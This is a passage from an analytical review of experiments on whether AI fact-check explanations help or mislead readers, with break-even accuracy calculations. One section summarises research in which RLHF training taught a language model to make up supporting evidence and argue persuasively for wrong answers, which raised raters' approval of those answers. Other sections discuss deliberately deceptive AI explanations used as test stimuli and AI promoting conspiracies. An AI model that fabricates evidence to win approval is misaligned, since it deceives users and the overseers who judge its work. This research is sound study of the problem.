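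People who had both the passages and the explanation still rejected some correct explanations. Misreading the evidence accounted for 38.1% of these mistakes, and insufficient evidence for 28.6%. For example, ChatGPT correctly concluded that the evidence did not support the false claim that the Bee Gees went on tour eleven times. One participant found only a couple of tours in the passages and nothing about eleven, but still judged the claim true.

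People also couldn't rely on their own confidence. Those who had seen some form of help rated their confidence above 0.6 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1, even when they were wrong. People with passages were more confident than people with explanations alone, whether they were right or wrong.

### How accurate the AI has to be

Whether explanations help on average depends on how often the AI is right. Let G be the number of points that explanations gain over some alternative when the AI is right, and L the number they lose when it is wrong. With an AI that is right a share p of the time, explanations give higher overall accuracy when pG is greater than (1 − p)L, or

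p > L / (G + L).

Compared with no help, AI explanations raise readers' accuracy from 61% to 87% when the AI is right (G = 26 points) and lower it from 49% to 35% when the AI is wrong (L = 14 points). The explanations therefore improve accuracy overall if the AI is right more than 14/40, or 35%, of the time. This threshold is very low, since an AI that guessed at random would be right half the time.

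When the explanation was right, readers who saw it were 87% accurate, compared with 79% for readers who saw passages, a gain of 8 points. When it was wrong, they were 35% accurate, compared with 54%, a loss of 19 points. Explanations therefore have to be right about 70% of the time (19/27) to match passages overall. GPT-3.5 was right 78% of the time, slightly above that threshold, which is why the two groups had similar overall scores. If it had been right only 59.5% of the time, its accuracy without the passages, explanations would have helped readers less than passages did, but still more than no help.

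#### An AI that is right 95% of the time

Suppose the AI is right for 950 of 1,000 claims and readers otherwise behave as they did in the experiment.

| | Correct answers | Errors when the AI is right | Errors when the AI is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 604 | 370 | 26 |
| Passages | 778 | 200 | 23 |
| Explanation | 844 | 124 | 32 |

(The rows may not sum exactly to 1,000 because of rounding.)

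Readers are now nearly seven points more accurate with explanations than with passages, although they are just as easily misled as before. Wrong explanations cause about ten more errors than passages would on the same claims, but right explanations prevent 76 errors on the other claims. A reader who accepted every verdict would get 950 right, so most of the remaining errors in the explanation group come from rejecting verdicts that were right.

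Overall accuracy weights all errors equally, but some may be worse than others. On these figures, passages would be preferable only if an error on a claim the AI gets wrong were more than eight times as harmful as an error on a claim it gets right. That could be true for a medical claim but seems unlikely for baseball trivia.

The table also shows the passage group's accuracy rising from 73% to 78% as the AI improves, even though that group never sees the AI. This is an artefact of the formula, which treats a better AI as one that faces a larger share of the easier claims. If the claims stay the same, people with passages should stay at 73% and people without help at 59%. The break-even points then become about 73% and 46%, respectively. Explanations still come out ahead when the AI is 95% accurate, by a wider margin.

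### Whether readers would behave the same with a better AI

The larger assumption is that readers would go on accepting 87% of right verdicts and 65% of wrong ones. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) provides some support for treating behaviour as stable. In its fact-checking experiment, participants saw an AI's estimate of the probability that a statement was true, without an explanation. The researchers measured how often people judged correctly at each level of the estimate, then used those same rates to predict accuracy under five arrangements. In one, for example, the AI decided the cases it was confident about and people judged only the uncertain ones. All five predictions were within 1.6 percentage points of the results.

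People put in less effort when the AI was confident, but this only slightly affected how well they judged. Their bigger mistake was giving the AI too little weight, mainly because they were overconfident in their own information. When the AI was confident, they would have done better by following it. This matches the 95% example, where most errors come from rejecting correct verdicts.

In a 2026 version of the paper, Agarwal and colleagues used the same curve to estimate the effect of replacing the original GPT-4o with GPT-5.6 Sol. The best arrangement would still leave some claims to people, but would be only negligibly more accurate than letting the AI decide everything. This is a projection, since no participant worked with the newer model. The result also applies only partly to verdict explanations, because readers can adjust to a stated probability claim by claim, whereas explanations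 may be worded with equal confidence every time.

#### When better AI makes people less careful

A field experiment with recruiters suggests the opposite. In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell’Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters to review 44 résumés and varied the quality of the AI recommendations they received. Recruiters with the better AI assessed the applications less accurately than those with the worse AI, who spent more time on the résumés and were less likely to select the recommended candidate automatically. These effects came mainly from more experienced recruiters.

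People may also adjust to the mistakes they notice. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026) preregistered the hypotheses that people use an AI less after seeing more errors, and that errors on easy tasks reduce use more than errors on hard ones. Earlier research found that people think a model is less accurate when it fails at something easy. If this holds for fact-checks, readers will trust a better AI more, because its errors are rarer and probably fall on harder claims. Readers also often never find out that a verdict was wrong.

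More trust would increase overreliance, but it would also increase overall accuracy if the AI is usually right. If readers accepted 10 percentage points more of both its right and wrong verdicts, overreliance would rise from 65% to 75%. Overall accuracy would change by 10 × (2p − 1) points, where p is the share of verdicts the AI gets right, so it would rise by 9 points for an AI that is right 95% of the time. For a highly accurate AI that people have learned to trust, the estimate of 84% overall accuracy is therefore probably too low, and the estimate of 35% accuracy when the AI is wrong is probably too high.

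#### When wrong explanations become more convincing

Training can also change the explanations themselves. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) studied reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common training method that rewards a model for answers people are likely to approve. They trained a small language model to answer questions about long passages and argue for its answers. Then 35 experienced readers had three minutes per question to decide which of two answers was correct.

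The training barely improved the model's answers. But on questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, readers approved 41.0% of its answers before training and 65.1% after. With a more general reward, approval rose from 46.7% to 70.2%. The trained model learned to pick out or make up supporting evidence and to argue more consistently for wrong answers.

These models were small by current standards, so the size of the effect may not carry over to newer ones. But consistency matters for the results of Si and colleagues, because their participants caught wrong explanations mostly when the explanations contradicted themselves. If a newer model never contradicted itself, and readers found no other way to catch those errors, their accuracy on wrong explanations would fall from 35% to about 21%. The AI would then have to be right 80% of the time, rather than 70%, for explanations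 to help readers as much as passages do. If the AI were right 95% of the time, readers' overall accuracy would drop by less than one percentage point, so a study that reported only the average would probably miss the change.

### How firm the figures are

Each participant saw only four or five wrong explanations, so the 35% figure rests on about 70 judgements by 16 people. Si and colleagues report that accuracy was significantly lower than with no help. But the reported spread between participants implies a 95% interval of roughly −2 to 30 points for the 14-point drop, which includes zero. The 19-point difference from passages is somewhat more certain, with an interval of roughly 2 to 36 points.

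The break-even point of 70% is even less certain, because it depends on the 8-point gain when the AI is right, which has a margin of error of about 10 points either way. A true gain of 4 points would put the break-even point at 83%, and a gain of 12 points would put it at 61%.

No group saw ChatGPT's verdict without the reasons, so the verdict alone might have misled people just as much. The claims were also deliberately tricky, and the model dates from 2023. Larger studies with newer models are therefore especially useful.

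### Studies with newer models

Several later studies found similar benefits on average. In *CANDY* (2025), people with four levels of education, from elementary school to a master's degree, checked Chinese claims more accurately with GPT-4o than alone. But an average gain can hide lower accuracy when the AI is wrong. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), a larger study than the one by Si and colleagues, confirmed that explanations also increase overreliance.

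The closest large test is Google DeepMind's *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025). The researchers built a fact-checking assistant on Gemini 1.5 Pro and had ten groups of about 72 people rate sentences from real Gemini answers. The main analysis covers the 280 sentences on which the assistant was least confident, and its verdicts were right for only 60.5% of these.

When the assistant was right, people who saw its evidence, reasoning and verdicts judged 86% of the sentences correctly, compared with 71.3% for people without help. When it was wrong, people who saw all three were significantly less accurate than people without help, who judged 61.5% correctly. Jain and colleagues report an overall accuracy of 69.8% for the group that saw all three, which implies that it judged about 45% correctly when the assistant was wrong. People who saw only search results and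 quoted evidence judged 79.3% correctly when the assistant was right and 64.0% when it was wrong, so the evidence improved accuracy when the assistant was right and did not reduce it when the assistant was wrong.

Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *To Believe or Not To Believe*, ran a near-replication with 162 people recruited online in the United States. Participants checked AI-generated answers to questions about three news articles on threatened animals, such as where a study took place or what it found. The researchers had replaced about 30% of the answers with plausible wrong ones. To check the answers, people had the full article, three retrieved passages, or an explanation by the language model GPT-OSS-20B.

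Overall accuracy was 85.7% with the article, 83.1% with passages and 80.8% with explanations, differences that were not significant. People were fastest with explanations, taking 25 seconds per answer compared with 33 for passages and 46 for the article. But they accepted 86.5% of the answers when they had explanations, although only about 70% were right. The acceptance rates and overall accuracies together suggest that people caught around 40% of the wrong answers with explanations, compared with around 81% with passages and 74% with the article.

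The experiment by Irons and colleagues may even understate the danger. They asked the model to justify every answer, but for some wrong answers the model's output explained why the answer was incorrect, and they kept those explanations in the experiment.

The break-even calculation gives similar results in all three studies, even though the tasks and models differed. The table compares passages or quoted evidence with explanations. The 45% figure and all the accuracies for Irons and colleagues are estimates from the published totals.

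| | AI right: passages | AI right: explanation | AI wrong: passages | AI wrong: explanation | Break-even |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Si and colleagues | 79% | 87% | 54% | 35% | 70% |
| Jain and colleagues | 79% | 86% | 64% | 45% | 74% |
| Irons and colleagues | 84% | 98% | 81% | 40% | 74% |

Some of this agreement is probably luck, given the margins of error, but it suggests that an AI has to be right roughly three-quarters of the time before readers are more accurate overall with its explanations than with source passages. Many current systems will reach that rate on ordinary claims, but the threshold matters for claims that are difficult for an AI, as in the experiment by Jain and colleagues.

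The threshold also depends on the readers. When Jain and colleagues repeated their tests with more practised raters, accuracy on the difficult sentences was 74.1% without help. Showing the assistant's full output, including its confidence, lowered accuracy to 70.0%, and showing evidence alone no longer made a significant difference. People who already check claims well gain less from a right explanation, but a wrong one can still mislead them.

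In some studies, wrong explanations did no measurable harm. Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026), in *Show me the evidence*, found that people did not use wrong AI verdicts significantly more when they could open the evidence with one click. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, showed people GPT-5-mini's two most likely answers, each with a brief explanation, for questions on which the model was least confident. Accuracy rose by 17.4 points where the model's answer was right and did not change significantly where it was wrong. Most of these questions were not fact-checks, and seeing two candidate answers is closer to a two-sided explanation than to a single verdict. Xu and colleagues attribute the overall improvement mainly to people adopting right answers, and found little sign that people had become better at catching the model's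 mistakes.

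## What an explanation adds to a bare AI verdict

A wrong verdict can mislead people even without an explanation. Someone who is unsure about a claim may sensibly follow an AI that is usually right, and will then be misled whenever the AI is wrong.

In the experiment by Si and colleagues, readers adopted 65% of the wrong verdicts that came with an explanation, while people without help gave the same wrong answers 51% of the time. Nobody knows how often people would have given those answers after seeing only the verdict. If the figure were also 65%, the explanations would have made no difference. If it were 51%, they would have caused the whole increase. If it were 75%, they would have reduced errors, perhaps by giving readers a chance to notice a mistake.

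Let N, V and E be the rates of wrong answers with no help, with the verdict alone, and with the verdict and its explanation. Then

E − N = (V − N) + (E − V).

The first bracket is the effect of the verdict, and the second is what the explanation adds. Si and colleagues had no verdict-only group, so they measured only the combined effect on the left-hand side. Someone deciding whether a fact-checker should show its reasons needs to know what the explanation adds.

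### An experiment with a verdict-only group

Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2025), in *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs*, ran a preregistered experiment with such a group. The published article covers the 589 people who judged news headlines. In a preprint, Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024), in *Deceptive AI Systems That Give Explanations Are More Convincing*, had also reported on people who judged trivia, and gave a total of 1,192 participants. (The sizes of the separate groups add up to 1,199.)

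Each person judged 20 headlines or 20 trivia items. They rated each one on a slider from 1 ("definitely false") to 5 ("definitely true"), saw feedback from an AI system, and could then revise their rating. About half of the feedback was deliberately wrong, which the researchers told participants only at the end. Among the headline readers, 289 saw only a verdict, such as "This is false", and 300 saw a verdict followed by reasons.

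One of the true headlines reported that Joe Biden had visited US troops in Poland. The right explanation was that Biden was in Poland in March. The wrong one was that he had never visited troops in Poland, only troops in Germany who might later go there. The wrong explanation is more specific and, if its facts were correct, would show that the headline was false. The right one doesn't fully show that the headline was true, because Biden could have been in Poland without visiting any troops.

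Danry and colleagues can separate the effect of a wrong verdict from the difficulty of the claim because every headline had both a right and a wrong version of the verdict. In the experiment by Si and colleagues, wrong verdicts were concentrated on the harder claims, as even people without help did worse on the claims that ChatGPT got wrong.

### How far the reasons moved belief

The table gives average belief after the feedback, worked out from the published regression, a statistical model that estimates the effect of each condition.

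| | Right verdict alone | Right verdict with reasons | Wrong verdict alone | Wrong verdict with reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False headlines | 1.68 | 1.61 | 2.39 | 2.64 |
| True headlines | 3.62 | 3.77 | 2.61 | 2.36 |
| Gap between true and false headlines | 1.94 | 2.16 | 0.22 | −0.28 |
| False trivia | 2.29 | 2.27 | 3.48 | 3.47 |
| True trivia | 3.81 | 3.90 | 2.43 | 2.25 |

Danry and colleagues report that wrong verdicts alone changed belief by +0.71 for false headlines and −1.72 for true ones, and that wrong explanations added +0.32 and −0.72. All four numbers match the regression table, but three of them don't measure quite what the paper's wording suggests.

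The +0.71 is the difference between a wrong and a right verdict on a false headline (2.39 − 1.68). For true headlines, the same comparison gives a drop of 1.01 points, from 3.62 to 2.61. The −1.72 is an interaction term, which measures how much one effect differs from another. Here it is the change in the gap between true and false headlines, which shrank from 1.94 points with right verdicts to 0.22 with wrong ones.

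The figures for explanations are also interaction terms. Adding reasons to a wrong verdict raised belief in false headlines by 0.25 points and lowered belief in true ones by the same amount. The +0.32 is larger because it also includes the small benefit of reasons when the verdict was right. The published p-values (0.009 for the +0.32 and 0.0001 for the −0.72) are for the interaction terms, so they don't directly test the 0.25-point differences.

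Most of the harm came from the wrong verdict itself. Adding an explanation increased its effect by about a third on false headlines and a quarter on true ones. That was enough to change which headlines readers believed more. With the wrong verdict alone, they believed true headlines slightly more than false ones, but with an explanation added, they believed the false ones more.

(All these comparisons are with people who saw a right verdict. They are larger than the change from readers' own first ratings, because right verdicts moved belief in the other direction.)

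#### When reasons are worth adding

Reasons also helped when the verdict was right, widening the gap between true and false headlines by 0.22 points, but they narrowed it by 0.50 points when the verdict was wrong. By the break-even formula used earlier for explanations and passages, adding reasons improves average discernment if the AI is right more than 0.50/(0.22 + 0.50), or about 69%, of the time.

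This threshold is close to the earlier ones of 70% to 74%, but probably by coincidence, since those came from comparing explanations with source passages. It is also a rough estimate. The 0.22-point gain has a 95% interval of about 0.06 to 0.38. With the loss held at 0.50, a gain of 0.06 would put the threshold at 89%, and a gain of 0.38 would put it at 57%. For an AI that is right 95% of the time, giving reasons is better on average than giving a bare verdict anywhere in that range.

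#### Trivia

For trivia, adding an explanation to a wrong verdict had no significant further effect on belief. One of the false items was that a plane's black box is black. Readers of the wrong explanation were told that its corrosion-proof paint is "commonly known as matte black", but black boxes are bright orange. On false items like this one, a bare wrong verdict raised belief by 1.19 points, far more than it did for headlines.

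Danry and colleagues suggest that people need less persuading about trivia because less is at stake. Another possibility is that participants knew less about the trivia and so had less reason to doubt the verdict. They rated their knowledge of false trivia lower than their knowledge of false headlines (2.25 compared with 2.71 out of 5). But their ratings for true items showed no such difference, so a lack of knowledge can be only part of the reason.

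### Whether wrong explanations persuade more than right ones

Danry and colleagues include the phrase "More Often than Honest Explanations" in the title of their published article, and in the abstract they describe deceptive explanations as more persuasive than honest ones. They base this on how far people moved the slider after reading an explanation. People moved it further after wrong explanations than after right ones, by 0.29 points on false headlines and 0.40 points on true headlines. The researchers did not preregister this comparison.

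It is also flawed, because people who already lean towards the truth have more room to move away from it than closer to it. On a scale of 1 to 5, someone who rates a false headline at 2 can lower that rating by only one point if the AI is right, but can raise it by three if the AI is wrong.

The published figures make it possible to allow for this. Subtracting the average change from the average final rating when the AI called a headline true, or adding it when the AI called it false, gives an estimate of people's starting ratings. This assumes that nearly everyone who changed their rating moved towards the AI's verdict. The assumption looks safe because the estimated starting ratings are almost the same whether the AI was right or wrong, at about 2.0 for false headlines and 3.2 to 3.3 for true ones.

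| | Average change | Room to move towards the verdict | Share of room used |
|---|---|---|---|
| False headline, right explanation | 0.39 | 1.0 | 39% |
| False headline, wrong explanation | 0.68 | 3.0 | 22% |
| True headline, right explanation | 0.54 | 1.8 | 31% |
| True headline, wrong explanation | 0.94 | 2.3 | 41% |

The last column is a group-level version of the weight of advice, the shift in belief as a share of the largest shift possible. By this measure, right explanations were more persuasive than wrong ones on false headlines, but wrong explanations were still more persuasive on true headlines. In both cases, the more persuasive explanation argued that the headline was false, so people may have found it easier to accept a debunking than a confirmation.

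Part of the difference between wrong and right verdicts also appears when the AI gives no reasons. If the verdict-only group started from the same ratings, wrong verdicts moved them by about 0.4 points on false headlines and 0.65 on true ones, while right verdicts moved them by about 0.3 and 0.35.

The same group reached a more modest conclusion in an earlier study, *Deceptive AI Systems That Give Explanations Are Just as Convincing* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2022). They had 128 people judge 14 headlines before and after reading an explanation. The scores are a weighted measure of accuracy.

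| | Before | After a right explanation | After a wrong explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| True headlines | 53.1% | 83.9% | 41.7% |
| False headlines | 62.7% | 79.3% | 25.8% |

Right and wrong explanations each changed accuracy by about 24 points on average. As a share of the largest change possible, right explanations had a larger effect on true headlines (66% compared with 21%), and wrong ones had a larger effect on false headlines (59% compared with 45%). The pattern was the opposite in the larger experiment. Each study used so few headlines that the result may depend mostly on which ones the researchers chose.

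*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) provides a cleaner test because average belief began near the midpoint, with similar room to move either way. People named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, then discussed it with an AI that argued for or against it. Nearly all of the theories were false. With the standard version of GPT-4o, belief rose by 11.9 points out of 100 when the AI argued for the theory and fell by 12.9 when it argued against it. The difference in size between these two shifts was not significant.

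Danry and colleagues suggested that wrong explanations might persuade more because they are novel. Participants in the conspiracy study said the misleading AI told them more that they hadn't heard before, yet it didn't change their beliefs any more on average. The study used conversations, which are much longer than verdict explanations, but its result doesn't support the idea that falsehoods are naturally more persuasive. The evidence better supports the 2022 interpretation that people are about as easily persuaded by a wrong explanation as by a right one.

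### Who was more easily misled

Danry and colleagues tested whether some kinds of readers were better at resisting wrong verdicts. These analyses are correlational because researchers can't randomly assign how thoughtful or well informed people are.

The researchers used three questions to measure **cognitive reflection**, the tendency to question the first answer that comes to mind. Earlier research had found that reflective people are better at spotting fake news, but in this study they were not significantly less affected by wrong verdicts, whether or not the verdicts came with reasons. A three-question test is coarse, so the researchers could have missed a small benefit.

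Bare wrong verdicts had a larger effect on people with more **trust in AI**. For a person one standard deviation above average in trust, the effect was larger by about 0.35 points on false headlines and 0.23 on true ones. Distrust therefore offered some protection, and adding reasons did not significantly change how much. However, participants answered the trust questions after all 20 items, so some may have reported more trust because they had just accepted the AI's verdicts. People's beliefs about the source may matter less than their general trust. In the 2022 study, Danry and colleagues told some participants that the explanations came from a human fact-checker, and this made no significant difference to accuracy.

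People with higher **self-rated knowledge** were no more gullible than others, but adding an explanation to a wrong verdict removed most of the advantage they otherwise had. Among people who saw only a wrong verdict, those one standard deviation higher in self-rated knowledge believed false headlines 0.16 points less. Among people who also saw the reasons, they believed them 0.05 points less. Danry and colleagues report that self-rated knowledge went with greater belief in false headlines after wrong explanations, and suggest that people who feel knowledgeable may be overconfident. However, the coefficient they cite (0.18, p = 0.02) is again an interaction term, which does not show this on its own.

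The order of the questions may also be partly responsible for this. Participants rated their knowledge of each topic after seeing the AI's feedback, and a confident explanation could make people feel they know more about a topic.

### Reasons that do not support the verdict

An explanation is logically valid if its verdict must be true whenever its reasons are true. The wrong explanation about Biden and Poland is valid. The wrong explanation for a false headline about Planned Parenthood announcing an "Abort-a-Palooza" described a nationwide bus tour with a different name. This explanation is invalid because the tour could be real and the headline still false.

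Wrong explanations of false headlines persuaded people less when they were invalid (average belief 2.35) than when they were valid (2.58). The 2024 preprint describes invalid explanations as increasing belief in false headlines, but the coefficient is negative (−0.35, p = 0.02), and the published article corrects the wording. For true headlines, validity made almost no difference (2.46 and 2.48).

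Danry and colleagues take the result as a reason to teach people logic. That fits with how participants in the experiment by Si and colleagues caught contradictions. But the evidence from Danry and colleagues is weaker than it looks, because they did not randomly assign valid and invalid reasons to the same headline. Only four false headlines had a wrong explanation that was logically valid, and seven had one that was invalid. Those seven included headlines that Dick Cheney had been hanged at Guantánamo Bay and that Michelle Obama had filed for divorce because her husband was gay. People may have rejected these headlines because they were absurd, whatever the logic of the explanations.

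It is also unclear which ratings the analysis included. According to the article, it covers only the 6,000 ratings made with an explanation, but the accompanying table lists all 11,780.

A further analysis in the preprint is consistent with the main result on validity. Danry and colleagues used GPT-4 to split each wrong explanation into separate statements, then to estimate how true each one would seem to the public and how well it would seem to support the verdict. For false headlines, readers' beliefs shifted more when the statements seemed to support the verdict, but how true the statements seemed had no significant effect. The analysis was exploratory, relied on GPT-4's estimates of readers' perceptions, and covered the same few headlines.

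### Selected explanations from an early model

GPT-3, a predecessor of the model behind ChatGPT, wrote the explanations. The researchers gave it example justifications from PolitiFact and had it complete sentences beginning "This is true because" or "This is false because". It wrote five right and five wrong explanations for each of 40 headlines. A program ranked them by how closely they matched the headline and how little repetition they contained. The researchers then checked the facts and logic of the highest-ranked ones and kept one right and one wrong explanation for each of 28 headlines.

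The researchers made this selection deliberately to test wrong explanations at their best. A real fact-checker would also produce clumsier wrong explanations, which should add less to the verdict.

The explanations for right verdicts could have been better, however. For the false headline that Anthony Fauci had won the Nobel Peace Prize, the explanation was that Barack Obama had won it in 2009, which doesn't rule out a later prize for Fauci. A current model with access to search results should produce stronger reasons for right verdicts, so the benefit may be larger than 0.22 points with today's systems. But newer models can also argue more convincingly for a wrong verdict, so the harm could be greater.

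A bare verdict might also change people's beliefs more today. Participants received wrong feedback half the time, and those who noticed had good reason to discount the AI. People used to a system that is nearly always right would probably change their beliefs more based on its verdict alone, so an explanation could add less, as with the trivia.

### Other studies that compared verdicts with and without reasons

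Other studies have found mixed results. Kim and colleagues found in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* that explanations increased overreliance. Hsu and colleagues, who tested only correct verdicts, found no significant difference between explanations and bare warning tags on false claims. Warren and colleagues found that people used wrong verdicts 39.5% of the time with explanations and 35.5% without, which was also not a significant difference. Their participants could open the evidence behind each verdict, whereas the AI feedback in Danry and colleagues' experiment came with no sources to check.

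## AI fact-checks of news, as fixed text and in conversation

Danry and colleagues chose the AI's explanations in advance and made about half of them wrong. People who ask a chatbot about a news story get whatever it produces, which may be a right verdict, a wrong one or no clear verdict. Two experiments tested how such unselected fact-checks affect people's views of political headlines. In one, people read saved ChatGPT answers and became no better at telling true headlines from false ones. In the other, people questioned a live chatbot, and their trust in the headlines usually moved in the right direction.

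### Saved answers from ChatGPT

DeVerna and colleagues showed 2,159 Americans the same 40 political news stories, laid out like Facebook posts. Half of the stories were true, and half favoured each party. Some participants answered whether they believed each headline, and others answered whether they would share it. The researchers divided both sets of people into four groups:

- **Control:** only the headlines.
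- **Forced:** a ChatGPT fact-check below every headline.
- **Optional:** a button that revealed the ChatGPT fact-check.
- **Human:** a fact-check written by people below every headline.

In January 2023, the researchers gave each headline to ChatGPT (GPT-3.5, without web search), asked whether it was likely to be true, and saved the answer. ChatGPT called 18 of the 20 false headlines false and was unsure about the other two. It called only 3 of the 20 true headlines true, called 4 false, and was unsure about 13. A typical unsure answer was that the event was possible but that ChatGPT had no information about it.

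The true stories were more recent than the false ones, so ChatGPT may have been less likely to see them in training. DeVerna and colleagues call this the "breaking news problem".

On average, the ChatGPT fact-checks did not improve belief discernment. It was 4.5 percentage points lower in the forced group than in the control group (95% interval −10.0 to +0.9) and 0.3 points lower in the optional group. With human fact-checks, it was 18.1 points higher. The results for sharing were similar, with almost no change from ChatGPT and a 9.0-point improvement from the human fact-checks.

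#### Why the human fact-checks did better

These results don't show that people trust human fact-checkers more than ChatGPT. The researchers did not tell participants who had written the human fact-checks. Those fact-checks were also always correct, and each opened with a clear verdict, followed by a comment on the publisher's reliability and a few supporting details. ChatGPT gave a clear and correct verdict on only 21 of the 40 headlines.

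The human fact-checks raised the share of people who believed true headlines by 15.6 points and lowered belief in false headlines by only about 2.4 points. They therefore helped mainly by confirming true stories, which ChatGPT did only three times.

Another weakness of the comparison is that participants were not randomly assigned between the human group and the others. The researchers added the human fact-checks in 2024 at the request of reviewers, a year after collecting the rest of the data, and the people recruited in the two years may have differed.

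The researchers also excluded everyone who failed an attention check. In each group with a recorded failure rate, that was 50% to 67% of people, so the results describe fairly careful readers.

#### Right, wrong and unsure verdicts

Although the average does not show this, belief in true headlines that ChatGPT had called false was 12.75 points lower in the forced group than in the control group. People in the forced group were also 9.12 points more likely to believe false headlines when ChatGPT's verdict was uncertain.

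The table gives the paper's regression estimates for all five combinations, adjusted for age and education. They differ slightly from the raw figures above.

| Headline and ChatGPT's verdict | Number of headlines | Change in belief (points) |
|---|---|---|
| True, called true | 3 | +4.8 |
| True, unsure | 13 | +1.2 |
| True, called false | 4 | −12.0 |
| False, unsure | 2 | +9.8 |
| False, called false | 18 | +2.9 |

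Weighting each row by its number of headlines reproduces the 4.5-point drop in discernment. The four true headlines that ChatGPT labeled false account for 2.4 points of the drop, and the two false headlines it labeled unsure account for 1.0. The 18 false headlines it correctly labeled false account for 2.6, because people believed them slightly more after reading the fact-check. The remaining true headlines offset 1.5 points.

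The rise in belief in correctly debunked headlines may be due to chance. It was significant in the regression but not in the raw averages, so DeVerna and colleagues left it out of their main text. But the correct verdicts clearly did not reduce belief, whereas in the experiments Martel and Rand pooled, warning labels cut belief in false headlines by more than a quarter. Wrong and unsure verdicts therefore explain only part of why ChatGPT's fact-checks didn't help.

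People often disregard good advice from an AI. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) analysed ten datasets of human decisions, including the one from this experiment. When people disagreed with an AI that was right, they adopted its answer only 34% of the time. When they disagreed with an AI that was wrong, they kept their own correct answer 80% of the time. People were therefore somewhat more willing to follow right advice than wrong advice, but they mostly stuck with their first judgement.

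ChatGPT's verdicts also affected sharing. People were 11.1 points more willing to share true headlines it had called true, and 9.8 points more willing to share false headlines it was unsure about.

#### People who chose to open the fact-check

People in the optional belief group opened about 22 of the 40 fact-checks on average. Across the optional groups, about half the people opened nearly all the fact-checks, and the rest opened only a few.

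When ChatGPT correctly called a headline false, people who opened the fact-check were 29 percentage points more likely to believe the headline than people who did not open it. If opening the fact-check caused this difference, reading that a headline is false would make people much more likely to believe it.

The randomised comparisons rule this out as the main explanation. If opening a fact-check raised belief by 29 points, and people opened just over half of them, the optional group as a whole should have believed false headlines about 16 points more than the control group. The actual difference was about half a point. In the forced group, where everyone saw the fact-checks, belief in these headlines was only about 3 points higher.

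Most of the 29-point gap must therefore come from differences in who opened the fact-checks and for which headlines. DeVerna and colleagues suggest that some people had already made up their minds and opened them to confirm what they believed or to see whether the AI was wrong.

### A live chatbot with web search

In *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information*, He, Horne and Nevo (2026) had 705 Americans question a chatbot about recent political headlines. The chatbot ran on GPT-5.1 and could search the web. It had to begin each answer with a verdict of "True", "False" or "Unverifiable", stay under 300 words and cite at least three sources, including one or two fact-checking sites if possible.

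Each participant rated their trust in eight headlines on a five-point scale. They then asked the chatbot at least one question about each headline and rated their trust in the headline again.

The researchers gave the chatbot a political slant because companies can do the same with chatbots on social media, such as Grok on X. One version searched left-leaning news outlets and was told to answer from a left-leaning perspective, and the other searched right-leaning outlets and was told to answer from a right-leaning perspective. In the first experiment, 412 people each used both versions, with four headlines per version. In the second, 293 people each chose one version and used it for all eight headlines.

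The chatbot correctly labelled 80% to 91% of true headlines and 85% to 91% of false ones, depending on the version and the experiment. The table shows the average change in trust.

| Headline and chatbot's verdict | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| True, right verdict | +0.93 | +1.09 |
| True, wrong verdict | −0.96 | −1.02 |
| True, "unverifiable" | −0.63 | +0.19 |
| False, right verdict | −0.78 | −0.85 |
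| False, wrong verdict | +0.45 | +0.27 |
| False, "unverifiable" | −0.49 | −0.66 |

For true headlines, a wrong verdict lowered trust by about as much as a right one raised it, which is a strong version of the tainted truth effect. For false headlines, right verdicts had about two to three times the effect of wrong ones.

That could mean people are better at resisting wrong verdicts on false headlines. But the chatbot usually gave the same verdict each time it checked a headline, so its wrong verdicts were concentrated on particular headlines. Those headlines may have been unusual in other ways that affected how people responded.

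#### The small role of political slant

Most people noticed the slant. When they could choose, 89% of liberals and 64% of conservatives picked the version that matched their politics. But how far people thought the chatbot's politics were from their own made no significant difference to how much their trust in false headlines fell.

There was a small effect on true headlines in the first experiment. When a headline favoured the other side, a right verdict increased trust less if people saw the chatbot as politically distant from them. He and colleagues measured the distances between the reader, the headline and the chatbot on seven-point scales. In their regression, each extra step between reader and chatbot changed the gain in trust by

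0.099 − 0.051 × (distance between reader and headline).

For a headline four steps away from the reader, each step reduced the gain by about 0.1 points, a small amount compared with the average gain of 0.93. The second experiment did not show this pattern, perhaps because most people had chosen a chatbot close to their own views.

### What an unsure verdict does

In one study, ChatGPT's unsure answers made people more likely to believe false headlines. In the other, "unverifiable" verdicts from the live chatbot lowered trust in false headlines. For true headlines, ChatGPT's unsure answers made almost no difference, while "unverifiable" verdicts lowered trust in one of the chatbot experiments and raised it slightly in the other.

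The wording may explain some of this. When ChatGPT answers that an event is possible but that it has no information, a sceptical reader may notice mainly that the answer treats the story as plausible. A chatbot that searches the news and then calls a story unverifiable gives the reader a reason for doubt, because news outlets would probably have covered a real event.

How people should respond also depends on which headlines make the AI unsure. Let t be the share of headlines that are true, and let a and b be the shares of true and false headlines about which the AI is unsure. Then

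chance that an unsure headline is true = at / (at + b(1 − t)).

ChatGPT was unsure about 65% of the true headlines and 10% of the false ones. Half of the headlines were true, so a headline it was unsure about had an 87% chance of being true (13 out of 15). A reader who knew this should have become more confident in a headline when ChatGPT was unsure. If an AI is unsure more often about false headlines, its uncertainty should make readers less confident. But readers can't tell from the word "unsure" which kind of AI they are using.

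Participants probably did not work this out, because their belief in the 13 true headlines barely changed. The increase in belief in false headlines also comes from only two stories, so it is weak evidence that unsure verdicts generally make false news more believable.

### Why the two experiments disagree

In PsyPost's *ChatGPT fact checks can reduce trust in accurate headlines study finds*, DeVerna says that the experiment used a single response from a now outdated version of ChatGPT, and that results may differ with other models or in more interactive settings. Similarly, He and colleagues attribute the disagreement between the studies to their own use of more recent headlines, live conversation and a chatbot set up for fact-checking with web search.

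#### More accurate verdicts

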